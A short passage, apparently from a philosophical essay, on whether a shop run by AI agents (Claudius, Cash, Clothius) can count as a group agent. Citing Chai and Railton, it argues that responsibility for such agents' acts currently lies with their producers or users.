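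Chai and Railton, like List and Kuipers, allow that an organised group such as a company can be an agent in its own right, so the shop as a whole might be an agent even if Claudius, Cash and Clothius each had a thin profile. But they say that, for now, responsibility for what such agents do appears to lie with the producer or the user. If Claudius had signed the onion contract, people at Anthropic or Andon Labs would have had to answer for it.
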